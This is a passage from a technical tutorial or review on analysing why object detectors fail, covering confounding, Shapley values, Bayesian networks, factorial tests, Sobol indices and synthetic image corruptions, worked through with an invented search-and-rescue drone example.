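miss rate = b₀ + b₁ × dusk + b₂ × small

where "dusk" and "small" are 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With equal numbers of people by day and at dusk, an ordinary least-squares fit to the invented data gives b₁ = 0.15. The formula assumes that dusk adds the same amount for large and small people, which is untrue in this table. Adding a term for the interaction, b₃ × dusk × small, lets the two gaps differ.

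None of the three methods can remove the influence of an unrecorded factor such as wind.

### Cells with no data

Suppose the service had never filmed small people at dusk. Stratification could not give the gap between day and dusk for small people, because the dusk rate would be missing. In matching, a small person filmed by day would have no dusk partner, so that person would have to be dropped or poorly matched with a large person. Regression would still produce an answer, but only by assuming that a pattern in the other cells also holds in the empty one.

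Three common models fit the remaining cells (0.04, 0.10 and 0.16) exactly and disagree about the empty one:

| Model | What dusk does | Predicted miss rate, small at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds 0.06 to the miss rate | 0.22 |
| Logistic | Multiplies the odds of a miss by 2.67 | 0.34 |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 | 0.40 |

The true rate in this invented example is 0.40, but the three filled cells provide no basis for choosing the multiplicative model. A more flexible surrogate, such as a random forest, does not help, because its prediction for an empty cell depends on how its trees happened to split the data elsewhere. The service can fly missions in the conditions it has no data for, justify a model with knowledge from outside the data, or limit its conclusion to people who appear large.

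The problem is worse if two factors always change together. If every dusk flight took place over rock and every daytime flight over grass, no analysis of those flights could separate the effect of light from that of terrain, because there would be no dusk flights over grass or daytime flights over rock for comparison.

### Shapley values when factors are related

Calculating a Shapley value requires the surrogate's output when only some factors are known, so the software has to fill in the rest. The marginal version draws the unknown factors from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which calls the marginal version "interventional", notes that the two versions give the same result only when the factors are independent.

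When factors are related, conditional Shapley values can credit a factor that the surrogate does not use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the simplest case, a function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁. X₂ does not affect the result, but if it varies with X₁, its conditional Shapley value is not zero.

In this version of the drone example, all the people are small, half of them seen by day and half at dusk. As before, 90 per cent of those at dusk are on rock and 90 per cent of those by day are on grass. The surrogate uses only the light and predicts a miss rate of 0.16 by day and 0.40 at dusk, so its average prediction is 0.28. For a person at dusk on rock, the prediction is 0.12 above the average, and this is the difference to divide between light and terrain.

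In the marginal version, knowing that the ground is rock leaves the expected prediction at 0.28, so terrain gets zero and light gets the full 0.12. In the conditional version, rock makes dusk 90 per cent likely and raises the expected prediction to 0.376. Averaging over both orders gives

terrain: ½ × (0.376 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.40) = 0.048

light: ½ × (0.40 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.376) = 0.072

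Terrain gets 40 per cent of the credit from a surrogate that never uses it.

The same calculation works for altitude and pixel size. Suppose that half of the daytime flights are high and half are low, with the same mixes of sizes as before, and that the surrogate uses only pixel size. For a small person filmed from a high altitude by day, the two versions can be set beside those for terrain:

| Case | Factor | Marginal | Conditional |
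|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, rock | Light (used) | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Dusk, rock | Terrain (ignored) | 0 | 0.048 |
| Small, high | Pixel size (used) | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Small, high | Altitude (ignored) | 0 | 0.018 |

The conditional version assigns credit to the ignored factor in both cases. This is reasonable for altitude, because flying lower would reduce the misses, but misleading for terrain, because flying over grass would not. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes how marginal values can hide a factor that acts through another, and how conditional values can lead people to change a factor that has no effect.

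Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management. They object that the marginal version tests a model on combinations that never occur, which can produce implausibly large values for closely related factors. With the drone, the marginal version might combine a very low altitude with an adult five pixels long, and the surrogate's output would be close to a guess.

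*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that marginal values are suited to describing how a particular model behaves, and conditional values to describing the correlations in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that giving credit to a factor the model doesn't use can help show whether the model relies on a proxy for that factor.

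Neither version is enough to show the rescue service what happens when real conditions change. Even the "interventional" version changes only a number that goes into the surrogate and leaves everything else as it was, whereas a real change of altitude also changes the pixel size. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes an alternative, causal Shapley values, which split a factor's contribution into direct and indirect parts. They require a diagram of which factors affect which, and different diagrams give different values for the same data.

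Removing related factors before the analysis, as Ponn and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not always eliminate it. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) kept related factors and used conditional Shapley values to study how well three camera and three LiDAR detectors found pedestrians in nuScenes. For the camera detectors, the most important factors included distance and angular size, which are linked by geometry. Both would change if a pedestrian came closer, so the way the Shapley values divide credit between them is of little use for predicting the effect.

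For one LiDAR detector, PointPillars, wind direction and dew point also had moderate importance in the surrogate, although simpler measures of one factor at a time had not identified them. The test data came from only 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and the weather values did not change within a scene. Wind direction may therefore have helped the surrogate identify particular scenes that were hard for other reasons. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that their results are not necessarily causal, partly because surrogates that predict equally well can rely on different factors.

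### Matching simulated pedestrians

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, used matching to test whether particular digital pedestrians were inherently hard to recognise. Their images came from CARLA, a driving simulator that draws its pedestrians from a fixed set of figures called assets. They trained a network, DeepLabv3+, to label every pixel of 7,394 street images, then measured how well it outlined each of 24,424 pedestrians in the training data, using the IoU between the predicted and true pixels.

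Assets 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores. To find out why, Gannamaneni and colleagues compared each of them with the four best assets. For every pedestrian in the smaller group, they looked for the most similar one in the larger group, based on distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, bounding-box area and horizontal position in the image. They scaled each of these five factors to run from 0 to 1, calculated the straight-line distance between two pedestrians in these five dimensions, and discarded pairs more than 0.2 apart. If no pair was close enough, the method gave no result.

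The table shows how much higher the four best assets scored, before and after matching:

| Better asset | Raw gap to 9 | Matched gap to 9 | Raw gap to 23 | Matched gap to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The two weak assets, 9 and 23, have similar raw gaps, but matching almost removes the gap for asset 9 and slightly widens it for asset 23. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that asset 9 often appeared in difficult situations and that asset 23 is probably a real weakness. The first conclusion is supported by the scores of the asset 4 pedestrians matched with asset 9, which had an average IoU of only 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the rest of asset 4's pedestrians.

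Collecting more images of asset 9 would probably be a poor use of effort, while collecting more of asset 23 might help. The number of training images does not fully explain the scores, though, because asset 8 had far fewer images than asset 9 and scored much better.

One of the two causal assumptions behind the conclusion is that the five factors include everything else that affects the score and differs between the assets. An asset that the simulator often placed against dark walls would break this assumption, because the background is not among the five. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked that the factors carry some information. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in score had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Pairing by more factors reduced it, with diminishing returns.

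The other assumption is that the asset does not affect any of the five factors. This is doubtful, because a small figure covers fewer pixels than a tall one at the same distance. If asset 9 were a child, matching on pixels would pair it with adults who were farther away and remove the effect of its body size. The small matched gap would then show only that asset 9 had little direct effect. To test the asset's total effect, the matching should use distance and visibility but leave out pixel count and box area.

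Gannamaneni and colleagues excluded pedestrians with an IoU of zero, which may also have distorted the results by making an asset with many complete misses look better than it was.

### Fog, distance and body size

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) studied whether the detector DETR finds some groups of pedestrians less well than others and how weather affects the gaps. They began with FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs annotated with people's apparent skin tone. On the full collection, DETR did best for the lightest skin tone and worst for the darkest at every level of artificial darkening.

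The result changed when Pathiraja and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same annotated skin tone. The detector then did better on people with darker skin on every measure except average confidence in correct detections. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that the mix of people in a photograph affects the detector. The filter may also have changed the kind of photograph, because an image with one person always passes it and a crowded one often doesn't. Either way, the original gap was not a reliable estimate of the effect of skin tone.

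They turned to CARLA to avoid such confounding. Each experiment used one type of pedestrian and one weather setting and produced about 1,000 images. They tested ten types of pedestrian at five levels of fog. The measure was average recall, the share of pedestrians the detector found, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table gives the largest gap between groups, in percentage points:

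| Fog setting | Gap by body size | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

The detector found small pedestrians (children) less often than adults, but the gap generally narrowed as fog thickened. Recall generally fell too, and when a detector finds few people of any size, there is less room for a gap in percentage points, so the narrower gap does not mean that fog makes the detector safer for children. As with dusk and small size in the drone table, a ratio of miss rates could show a different pattern.

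Pathiraja and colleagues then split the pedestrians into near, middle and far, and found that the difference in confidence between body sizes disappeared for near pedestrians. But they inferred distance from the area of the bounding box. A child has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, so the children in each group were probably closer to the car than the adults. The comparison therefore held roughly constant the size in the image, through which body size affects confidence. It also gave children an advantage in fog, because less fog lay between them and the camera. CARLA has exact distances, which would have shown whether nearby children are as easy to detect as nearby adults.

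The simulator experiments used only one figure for each skin tone, so any effect of skin tone could also come from that figure's shape or clothes, although the researchers chose similar clothes. A weather setting may also change more than one factor. Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that CARLA's cloud setting darkened the sky but brightened the surroundings.

### Drawing the causes as a network

A team can state its causal assumptions openly in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it affects. Each factor has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, or "parents". Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete set of conditions:

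Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes such a network for a LiDAR detector. Two experts chose seven variables and drew the arrows between them. Weather affects the road surface and the light, both of which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (how far an object extends beyond the sensor's view) affect whether the detector misses an object. The probabilities came from about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. For example, the probability of a miss under a given combination of conditions is the share of instances with that combination that the detector missed.

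The researchers divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and estimated a separate set of probabilities for each. This shows where the detector is weak, but it leaves fewer instances for each combination of factors. Some cells had a miss rate of zero right next to much higher rates, and the researchers said that those cells needed more data. The network predicted misses correctly 71.6 to 76.3 per cent of the time when it used one factor at a time. It is hard to tell whether this is good without the score for always giving the more common answer.

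They also used the network to look for the causes of misses, by calculating how likely each condition was given that a miss had occurred. This is weak evidence of causation, because common conditions accompany many misses even when they are easy. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people the drone films are in daylight and 100 are at dusk, with sizes equally mixed in both. The detector misses 90 people by day and 25 at dusk. This measure would suggest that daylight is the main cause, since 78 per cent of misses occur then, although the miss rate is 0.10 by day and 0.25 at dusk. To estimate the effect of the light, the service should compare those two rates, adjusted for common causes.

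In a second paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) searched for factors that the experts had left out. They classed a scene as unusual if the network gave more than 5 per cent of its instances probabilities as low as those of the rarest 5 per cent of the training data. Experts examined these scenes and suggested missing factors. The researchers then added a factor to the network and checked whether the number of unusual scenes fell.

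| Added factor | Effect on | Change in unusual scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

The comparison of motorway and city was inconclusive because the data contained almost 200,000 points from motorways and only 863 from cities.

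Adee and colleagues accepted traffic density as a common cause of occlusion and misses. In heavy traffic, vehicles hide one another, and the detector also misses more of them for other reasons. An analyst who studies the effect of occlusion should therefore adjust for traffic density. But an analyst who uses the same diagram to study the total effect of traffic density should not adjust for occlusion, because occlusion is a mediator, one of the ways density causes misses.

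The fall in unusual scenes shows that traffic density helps to predict misses and occlusion, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density may not be a confounder and that a missing third factor may explain its link with misses. Much of the causal argument therefore depends on the experts' knowledge of traffic. For the drone, that kind of knowledge would come from the pilots, who can say whether they flew higher because of the dusk or because of the trees.

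## Changing one factor at a time in simulated or edited images

To adjust recorded flights for confounding, an analyst has to know why certain conditions occurred together. Setting a condition deliberately avoids that problem. Suppose the rescue service uses software to darken copies of daytime images in which people appear small, then runs the drone's detector on both versions. Each pair shows the same person on the same slope at the same pixel size, so these factors can't explain a difference in the results. The pilots' habits can't explain it either, because they didn't affect which copy was dark.

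Simulated and edited images lose some realism. Software that only darkens the pixels leaves out the blur from longer exposures at dusk, so the comparison shows the effect of darker pixels, not the total effect of dusk. A simulator can change the light before it draws the scene, which also changes the shadows, but its people and hillsides only approximate real ones.

Some researchers control real light instead. Baek, Park and colleagues showed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 photographs contain real camera noise. But the screen gives off its own light, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out, so switching off the lamps does not darken an object the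 way dusk would darken a person. A later version of the dataset uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

### Testing every combination

The simplest experiment starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time. The service would test the drone on large people by day (a miss rate of 0.04), large people at dusk (0.10) and small people by day (0.16), but not on small people at dusk (0.40). It would therefore overlook the interaction of 0.18 between dusk and small size.

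A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it can measure interactions between factors. It also uses each image in more than one comparison. With 100 people in each cell, the service can compare 200 people by day with 200 at dusk, then regroup the same 400 to compare large with small.

The number of combinations grows quickly as more properties are edited. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three edits (contrast, scale and blur) with six levels each, including no change. Of the 216 combinations, 15 change one property, 75 change two and 125 change all three. If the edits act independently, most of these tests are unnecessary, because the effect of a combination can be predicted from the effects of its single edits. For example, if one edit leaves 90 per cent of answers correct and another leaves 80 per cent correct, the two together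 should leave 72 per cent correct (0.9 × 0.8). A statistical test can show whether the measured results differ from such predictions by more than chance.

This product rule needs a correction when the model makes errors on unedited images. One detector in the study was right 82.2 per cent of the time before any edit. For two edits that don't affect accuracy, the rule would predict 0.822 × 0.822, or about 68 per cent, and we would wrongly infer an interaction. Dividing by the baseline accuracy fixes this. For the drone, the corrected prediction for small people at dusk is 0.90 × 0.84 / 0.96, or about 79 per cent, but the detector finds 60 per cent of them.

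Arif and colleagues also trained a random forest on tests with at most two edits and used it to predict the results of tests with three. When it predicted average accuracy over the 27 combinations in which all three edits were strong, its largest error across four image tasks and one language task was 0.109. That may be accurate enough for deciding what to test next, but the forest could still miss a failure that appears only when three conditions coincide.

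### Sobol indices

Once the results for all combinations are in, a Sobol index gives the share of their variance that comes from one factor. For a factor X and an output Y, the first-order index is

S = Var( E[Y | X] ) / Var(Y)

The numerator is calculated by averaging the output at each level of X and taking the variance of those averages.

For the drone, let Y be the miss rate and let all four cells be equally likely. The average is 0.175, and the total variance is

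(0.135² + 0.075² + 0.015² + 0.225²) / 4 = 0.018675

The average miss rate is 0.07 for large people and 0.28 for small ones. Each is 0.105 from the overall average, so size accounts for a variance of 0.105². The averages for day and dusk are 0.10 and 0.25, each 0.075 from the overall average, so light accounts for 0.075². The interaction accounts for the rest:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
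| Size | 0.011025 | 59% |
| Light | 0.005625 | 30% |
| Interaction | 0.002025 | 11% |
| Total | 0.018675 | 100% |

The total-effect index adds a factor's interactions to its own share, which gives 70 per cent for size and 41 per cent for light. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) describes Shapley effects, which instead divide the interaction between the factors and would give 64 per cent for size and 36 per cent for light. The simple division in the table requires factors that vary independently. A designed test can ensure this, but recorded flights usually can't.

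The Shapley values for one image, 0.15 for light and 0.21 for size in the drone example, are contributions to the difference in miss rate from a baseline image, and they could be negative for an easier image. Sobol indices are shares of the variation in miss rate across all the cells, so they have no sign and no baseline image.

The variance shares also don't measure how much a change would reduce the miss rate. Filming everyone by day would cut the average miss rate from 0.175 to 0.10, a 43 per cent reduction, although light accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance. The shares depend on how common each condition is. If only 1 person in 100 were filmed at dusk, light's share would fall to about 6 per cent, but dusk would still add 0.24 to the miss rate of a small person.

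A factor can account for a large share of the variation in a model's results even when its effect is tiny. *Cardiovascular function changes following lung resection* (2025) includes this warning in a study of simulated blood flow. If the drone missed 1.0 per cent of people by day and 1.2 per cent at dusk, regardless of their size, lighting would account for 100 per cent of the variation in the miss rate. An analyst should therefore report the miss rates alongside the shares.

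### Estimating the indices with fewer runs

Factors such as brightness vary continuously, so no table can list every combination of values. The usual sampling scheme takes N(d + 2) runs for d factors and a base sample size of N. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) used N = 8,192 for a formula that describes radio links to vehicles. With three factors, the same N would require 40,960 runs, which is easy for a formula but slow for a detector and impractical with real photographs.

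Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, reduced the number of runs by fitting a polynomial to the model's output. The drone table shows why this works. Let s be −1 for large and +1 for small people, and let l be −1 by day and +1 at dusk. Then

miss rate = 0.175 + 0.105 s + 0.075 l + 0.045 s l

gives all four cells exactly. The squares of the last three coefficients are the three variances in the table above. Generalized polynomial chaos, which has nothing to do with chaos theory, extends this to continuous factors. It uses polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under the chosen distribution of the factors, so the analyst can calculate every Sobol index directly from the fitted coefficients.

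Bahr and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because one fitted to the probability itself could go below 0 or above 1. Their shares therefore refer to the log-odds scale.

Their main test used a network that sorts photographs of aluminium welds into six classes, such as "good weld" and "burn-through". They took one photograph and made 1,000 versions with random brightness, rotation and tilt. Brightness ranged from black to twice the original, rotation went up to 30 degrees either way, and tilt up to 20 degrees. A polynomial of degree four fitted the output with a relative error of 0.057 and gave these shares:

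| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 37.0% |
| Brightness | 17.1% |
| Tilt and brightness together | 16.2% |
| Rotation | 11.0% |
| Tilt and rotation together | 9.6% |
| All three together | 6.1% |
| Brightness and rotation together | 3.0% |

Interactions between factors account for 35 per cent, which a test of one factor at a time would have missed. But the shares would change with the range over which each factor is varied, and Bahr and colleagues don't know whether the shares hold for other photographs. A drone team could repeat the analysis on a few hundred images and report how much the shares vary.

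Another test used a BMW classifier that checks which brand emblem a car has. The researchers changed the lamp and turned the emblem by hand instead of editing an image. With only 100 photographs, the relative error rose to 0.23. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest share, at 40 per cent, but the fit was too rough for its lead over rotation alone (37 per cent) to mean much.

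### Edited search-and-rescue images

The closest real counterpart to the drone example is *AegisBench*, a preprint from a Texas high school (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026). Vinaykumar and Kamasani edited images to imitate the conditions of floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes. The images came from HERIDAL, a collection showing wilderness from high altitude, and SARD, which shows staged rescue scenes from lower down. They applied nine edits, including smoke, rain, motion blur and low light, each at three levels of severity, and ran three detectors on every version. They chose the detectors' thresholds on clean images and kept them fixed, as a rescue service would have to.

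Low light harmed detection the most. The table shows recall, the share of people found, by loss of exposure in stops. Each stop halves the light, so a loss of 4.47 stops leaves about 4.5 per cent of it.

| Images | Detector | Clean | 1.60 stops | 2.94 stops | 4.47 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0 |
| HERIDAL | RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HERIDAL | YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
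| SARD | Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0 |
| SARD | RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0 |
| SARD | YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0 |

The thresholds did not cause the failures. At the largest loss, average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, was at most 0.010, so a lower threshold would have detected almost none of the missed people. Missing information in the images can't fully explain the failures either, at least at the mildest level, where Faster R-CNN found 45 per cent of the people in the HERIDAL images in which RT-DETR found none.

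A factorial test can't show an effect of size at a light level where the detector misses everyone, so the service should include light levels at which the detector still finds some people.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani then ran the SARD version of YOLOv11 on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of 759 people. This is consistent with the results on edited images, but the real images showed lit city streets instead of open country, and there was no daytime test on similar streets. Some of the failure may therefore come from the change of scene.

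The ranking of the other edits differed between the collections. At the highest severity, rain left recall at 0.778 to 0.855 on SARD but at most 0.056 on HERIDAL. Motion blur left 0.329 to 0.478 on SARD and almost nothing on HERIDAL. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had scaled these edits to the size of the image, not the size of the people, so they reject the conclusion that rain and blur are worse from high altitude. Most people in both collections were roughly 32 to 96 pixels across, but the blur was 100 pixels long on the large HERIDAL images and 16 on the small SARD ones, so the HERIDAL images were more blurred relative to the people in them. For the drone, it would be better to calculate the blur from the shutter time, flying speed and altitude.

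### A stop sign in a simulator

AegisBench applied its edits one at a time, so it can't show how darkness and rain act together. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a full factorial design in the CARLA simulator, testing every combination of conditions as a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction each had three levels and occlusion had four, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Passing required the average score of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

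Among the weather factors, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. Thicker fog lowered the scores at every degree of occlusion, and the scores varied most in thick fog with the sun below the horizon. Vassilev and colleagues reported these results as curves and heat maps and did not calculate variance shares, although their full grid would allow it.

Occlusion could cause a failure without bad weather. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign on a clear day, the average score was close to zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. With the same ambulance, the score passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres on a rainy night, and at 11 to 12 metres with cloud, rain, fog and darkness together. In these scenarios, which Vassilev and colleagues picked as illustrations, the ambulance caused most of the loss in performance, and weather and darkness shortened the distance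 at which the score passed 0.75 by only another metre or two.

Scores generally rose as the car got closer, but not always steadily. On the rainy night, the average reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 13.55.

The results understate the danger of rain because every scenario used the stopping distance for a dry road. By the study's calculation, a car at this speed may need 50.72 metres to stop on wet asphalt. Using the dry distance is reasonable for isolating the effect of rain on the detectors, but a safety requirement would also have to include its effect on braking.

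Vassilev and colleagues measured sensitivity mainly by how much the detectors disagreed, which can miss the worst failures. In a real drive at 25 miles per hour, with a person partly blocking the sign, all five detectors gave scores near zero until the car was 19 metres away, about its stopping distance. Because the detectors hardly disagreed, this would have looked like an easy case in an analysis that attributed disagreement to input factors.

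That drive and another at 10 miles per hour were the only real tests described in detail. Both confirmed that occlusion can delay or interrupt detection, but neither included fog or low sun, so the ranking of weather factors comes only from the simulator. CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera at speed.

### How far the results carry over

In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) compared artificially dimmed images with images taken in real fading light. They used YOLOv3-tiny, a detector that is now old, to find cones on a racing track. In real light, average precision was 0.793 in good conditions, 0.639 in late afternoon, 0.273 at sunset, 0.043 at dusk and 0.010 at night. Only 20 minutes separated the afternoon images from the night ones. Fursa and colleagues could reproduce these scores by adjusting how much they dimmed the daytime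 images. Because they chose the dimming to match the scores, the match does not show that the detector failed on the same cones or for the same reasons. In very low light, simulated objects had sharper edges than real ones because the simulation did not include blur or automatic changes in the camera's sensitivity.

The low-light edit in AegisBench reduces the light, adds noise and shifts the colours towards blue. Combining these changes makes the edit more realistic but harder to interpret, because it is unclear which one causes the misses. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest testing them separately at the same average brightness. The edit also doesn't simulate the automatic exposure that many real cameras use.

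Improvements on edited images may carry over only slightly to real ones. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani fine-tuned YOLOv11 on SARD images with mild and moderate darkening, its recall at the largest loss of exposure rose from 0 to 0.188. On the real night images, it found 4 of the 759 people instead of 2. If the service had tested the new detector only on edited images, it would have expected a much larger improvement.

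Artificial weather that looks real may still affect models differently from real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, adjusted its artificial rain and snow until two image statistics for each fell within the range found in real photographs. It states that this match does not show whether models would rank the same in real weather.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested exactly that for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured each model's accuracy on edited images and on real images of bad conditions, then calculated the correlation across models:

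| Edit | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 edits | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted how models rank in real fog better than artificial fog did, so an edit's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The figure for night is weak evidence about darkened images, because the standard brightness edit makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that edited images are a good substitute overall, but the evidence is weaker for attribution, which depends on the size of the drop in accuracy. A high correlation means that models which do well on edited snow also do well in real snow, but the real drop could still be twice as large.

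Simulated scenes can differ from real ones in even more ways, including object appearance, camera and background complexity, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). Real images to check against are often scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes one collection of only 101 real fog images.

The rescue service can collect its own comparison images by filming the same volunteers by day and at dusk, in the same places and from the same height. It can then darken the daytime images and compare all three sets. Suppose darkening raised the miss rate for people who appear small in the image from 0.16 to 0.28, while the real dusk images gave 0.40. The edit would have reproduced half of the increase seen at dusk. If adding motion blur to the darkened images brought the rate close to 0.40, blur would be a likely cause of the other half, and the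 service could test that by flying more slowly at dusk.

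## Finding which parts of an image raise uncertainty

Recorded conditions and planned experiments cover only the factors that someone thought of. Suppose the invented detector gives scores near 0.5 to many people on one slope, and the light, their size and the terrain don't explain why. A heat map, which shows how much each pixel contributes to the uncertainty, can help find the cause without metadata. If the values are repeatedly high where a boulder's shadow crosses a person's legs, the rescue service can add such shadows to its list of factors.

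### Why ordinary heat maps work poorly

Most heat maps explain why a network gave a class a high score. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Replacing the score with the entropy looks like an easy adaptation. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, the gradient for pixel i is then

∂H/∂xᵢ = log₂((1 − p) / p) × ∂p/∂xᵢ

The gradient of the detector's binary entropy with respect to each pixel is the gradient of the score p multiplied by log((1 − p)/p). This logarithm is the same for every pixel, so the entropy map highlights the same places as the score map. At p = 0.5, where the detector is least certain, the logarithm is zero and the entropy map is blank.

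With several classes or an ensemble, the two maps can differ, but the gradients often stay weak. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting maps can be uninterpretable scattered dots.

A gradient also describes only very small changes. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) took a handwritten digit that a network was uncertain about and changed it by a step in the direction given by the gradient. The network's uncertainty fell, but the result looked like noise instead of a clearer digit, so it did not show which stroke had caused the uncertainty.

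Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, usually a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the reference, so a black pixel gets zero however much it matters. In a dusk image, the darkest areas would therefore seem to contribute almost nothing. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) adds that the images along the path are unlike the training data, which puts noise into the map.

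### Searching for a similar image with less uncertainty

CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, avoids noisy results by searching only among plausible images. It relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn from a collection of images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image, x(z). CLUE looks for the list that minimises

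H(x(z)) + λ × Σᵢ |xᵢ(z) − xᵢ|

The first term is the uncertainty about the decoded image. The second is the total change from the original image x, and λ sets how much that change counts. The search starts from the original's encoding and adjusts z at most 35 times. The heat map shows the difference between the two images, squared but with its sign kept. A pixel that changes by 0.5 gets a value of 0.25 and one that changes by 0.1 gets only 0.01, so small changes barely show.

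For an unclear figure beside a boulder, the search could end with a clear person or a bare boulder, since either would make the detector certain. In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues did not penalize changes in the prediction. They suggest repeating the search from slightly different starting points to get several explanations. Ley, Bhatt and Weller later developed this idea in δ-CLUE (2021), which returns a diverse set of explanations for one input. A 2022 version learns changes that apply to whole groups of inputs, so each input does not need its own search.

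Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on artificial data whose true uncertainty they knew. They drew the data from a generative model that they had trained on real data and treated as the ground truth. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), combining the uncertainty removed with the size of the change. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.66 for a single step along the gradient and 0.38 for a method that replaces selected pixels. CLUE did worse than both alternatives for aleatoric uncertainty in a table of wine measurements, where it scored 0.14 and they scored 0.03 and 0.02.

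The CLUE paper also reports a user study with graduate students in machine learning. Each question showed one case that the network was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, then asked whether it would be certain about a third. Students were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62 per cent when it was picked by other people or at random, and 53 per cent when it came from a gradient step. The questions used tables about exam results and criminal reoffending, so the study does not show that people can learn as much from a heat map of a photograph.

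The heat map also depends on the autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a small one, simply encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the network much more certain. The map then marked details that the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. An autoencoder for hillsides might well fail to reproduce a person only 7 pixels long, and the map would then mark that person too.

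### Contributions that add up

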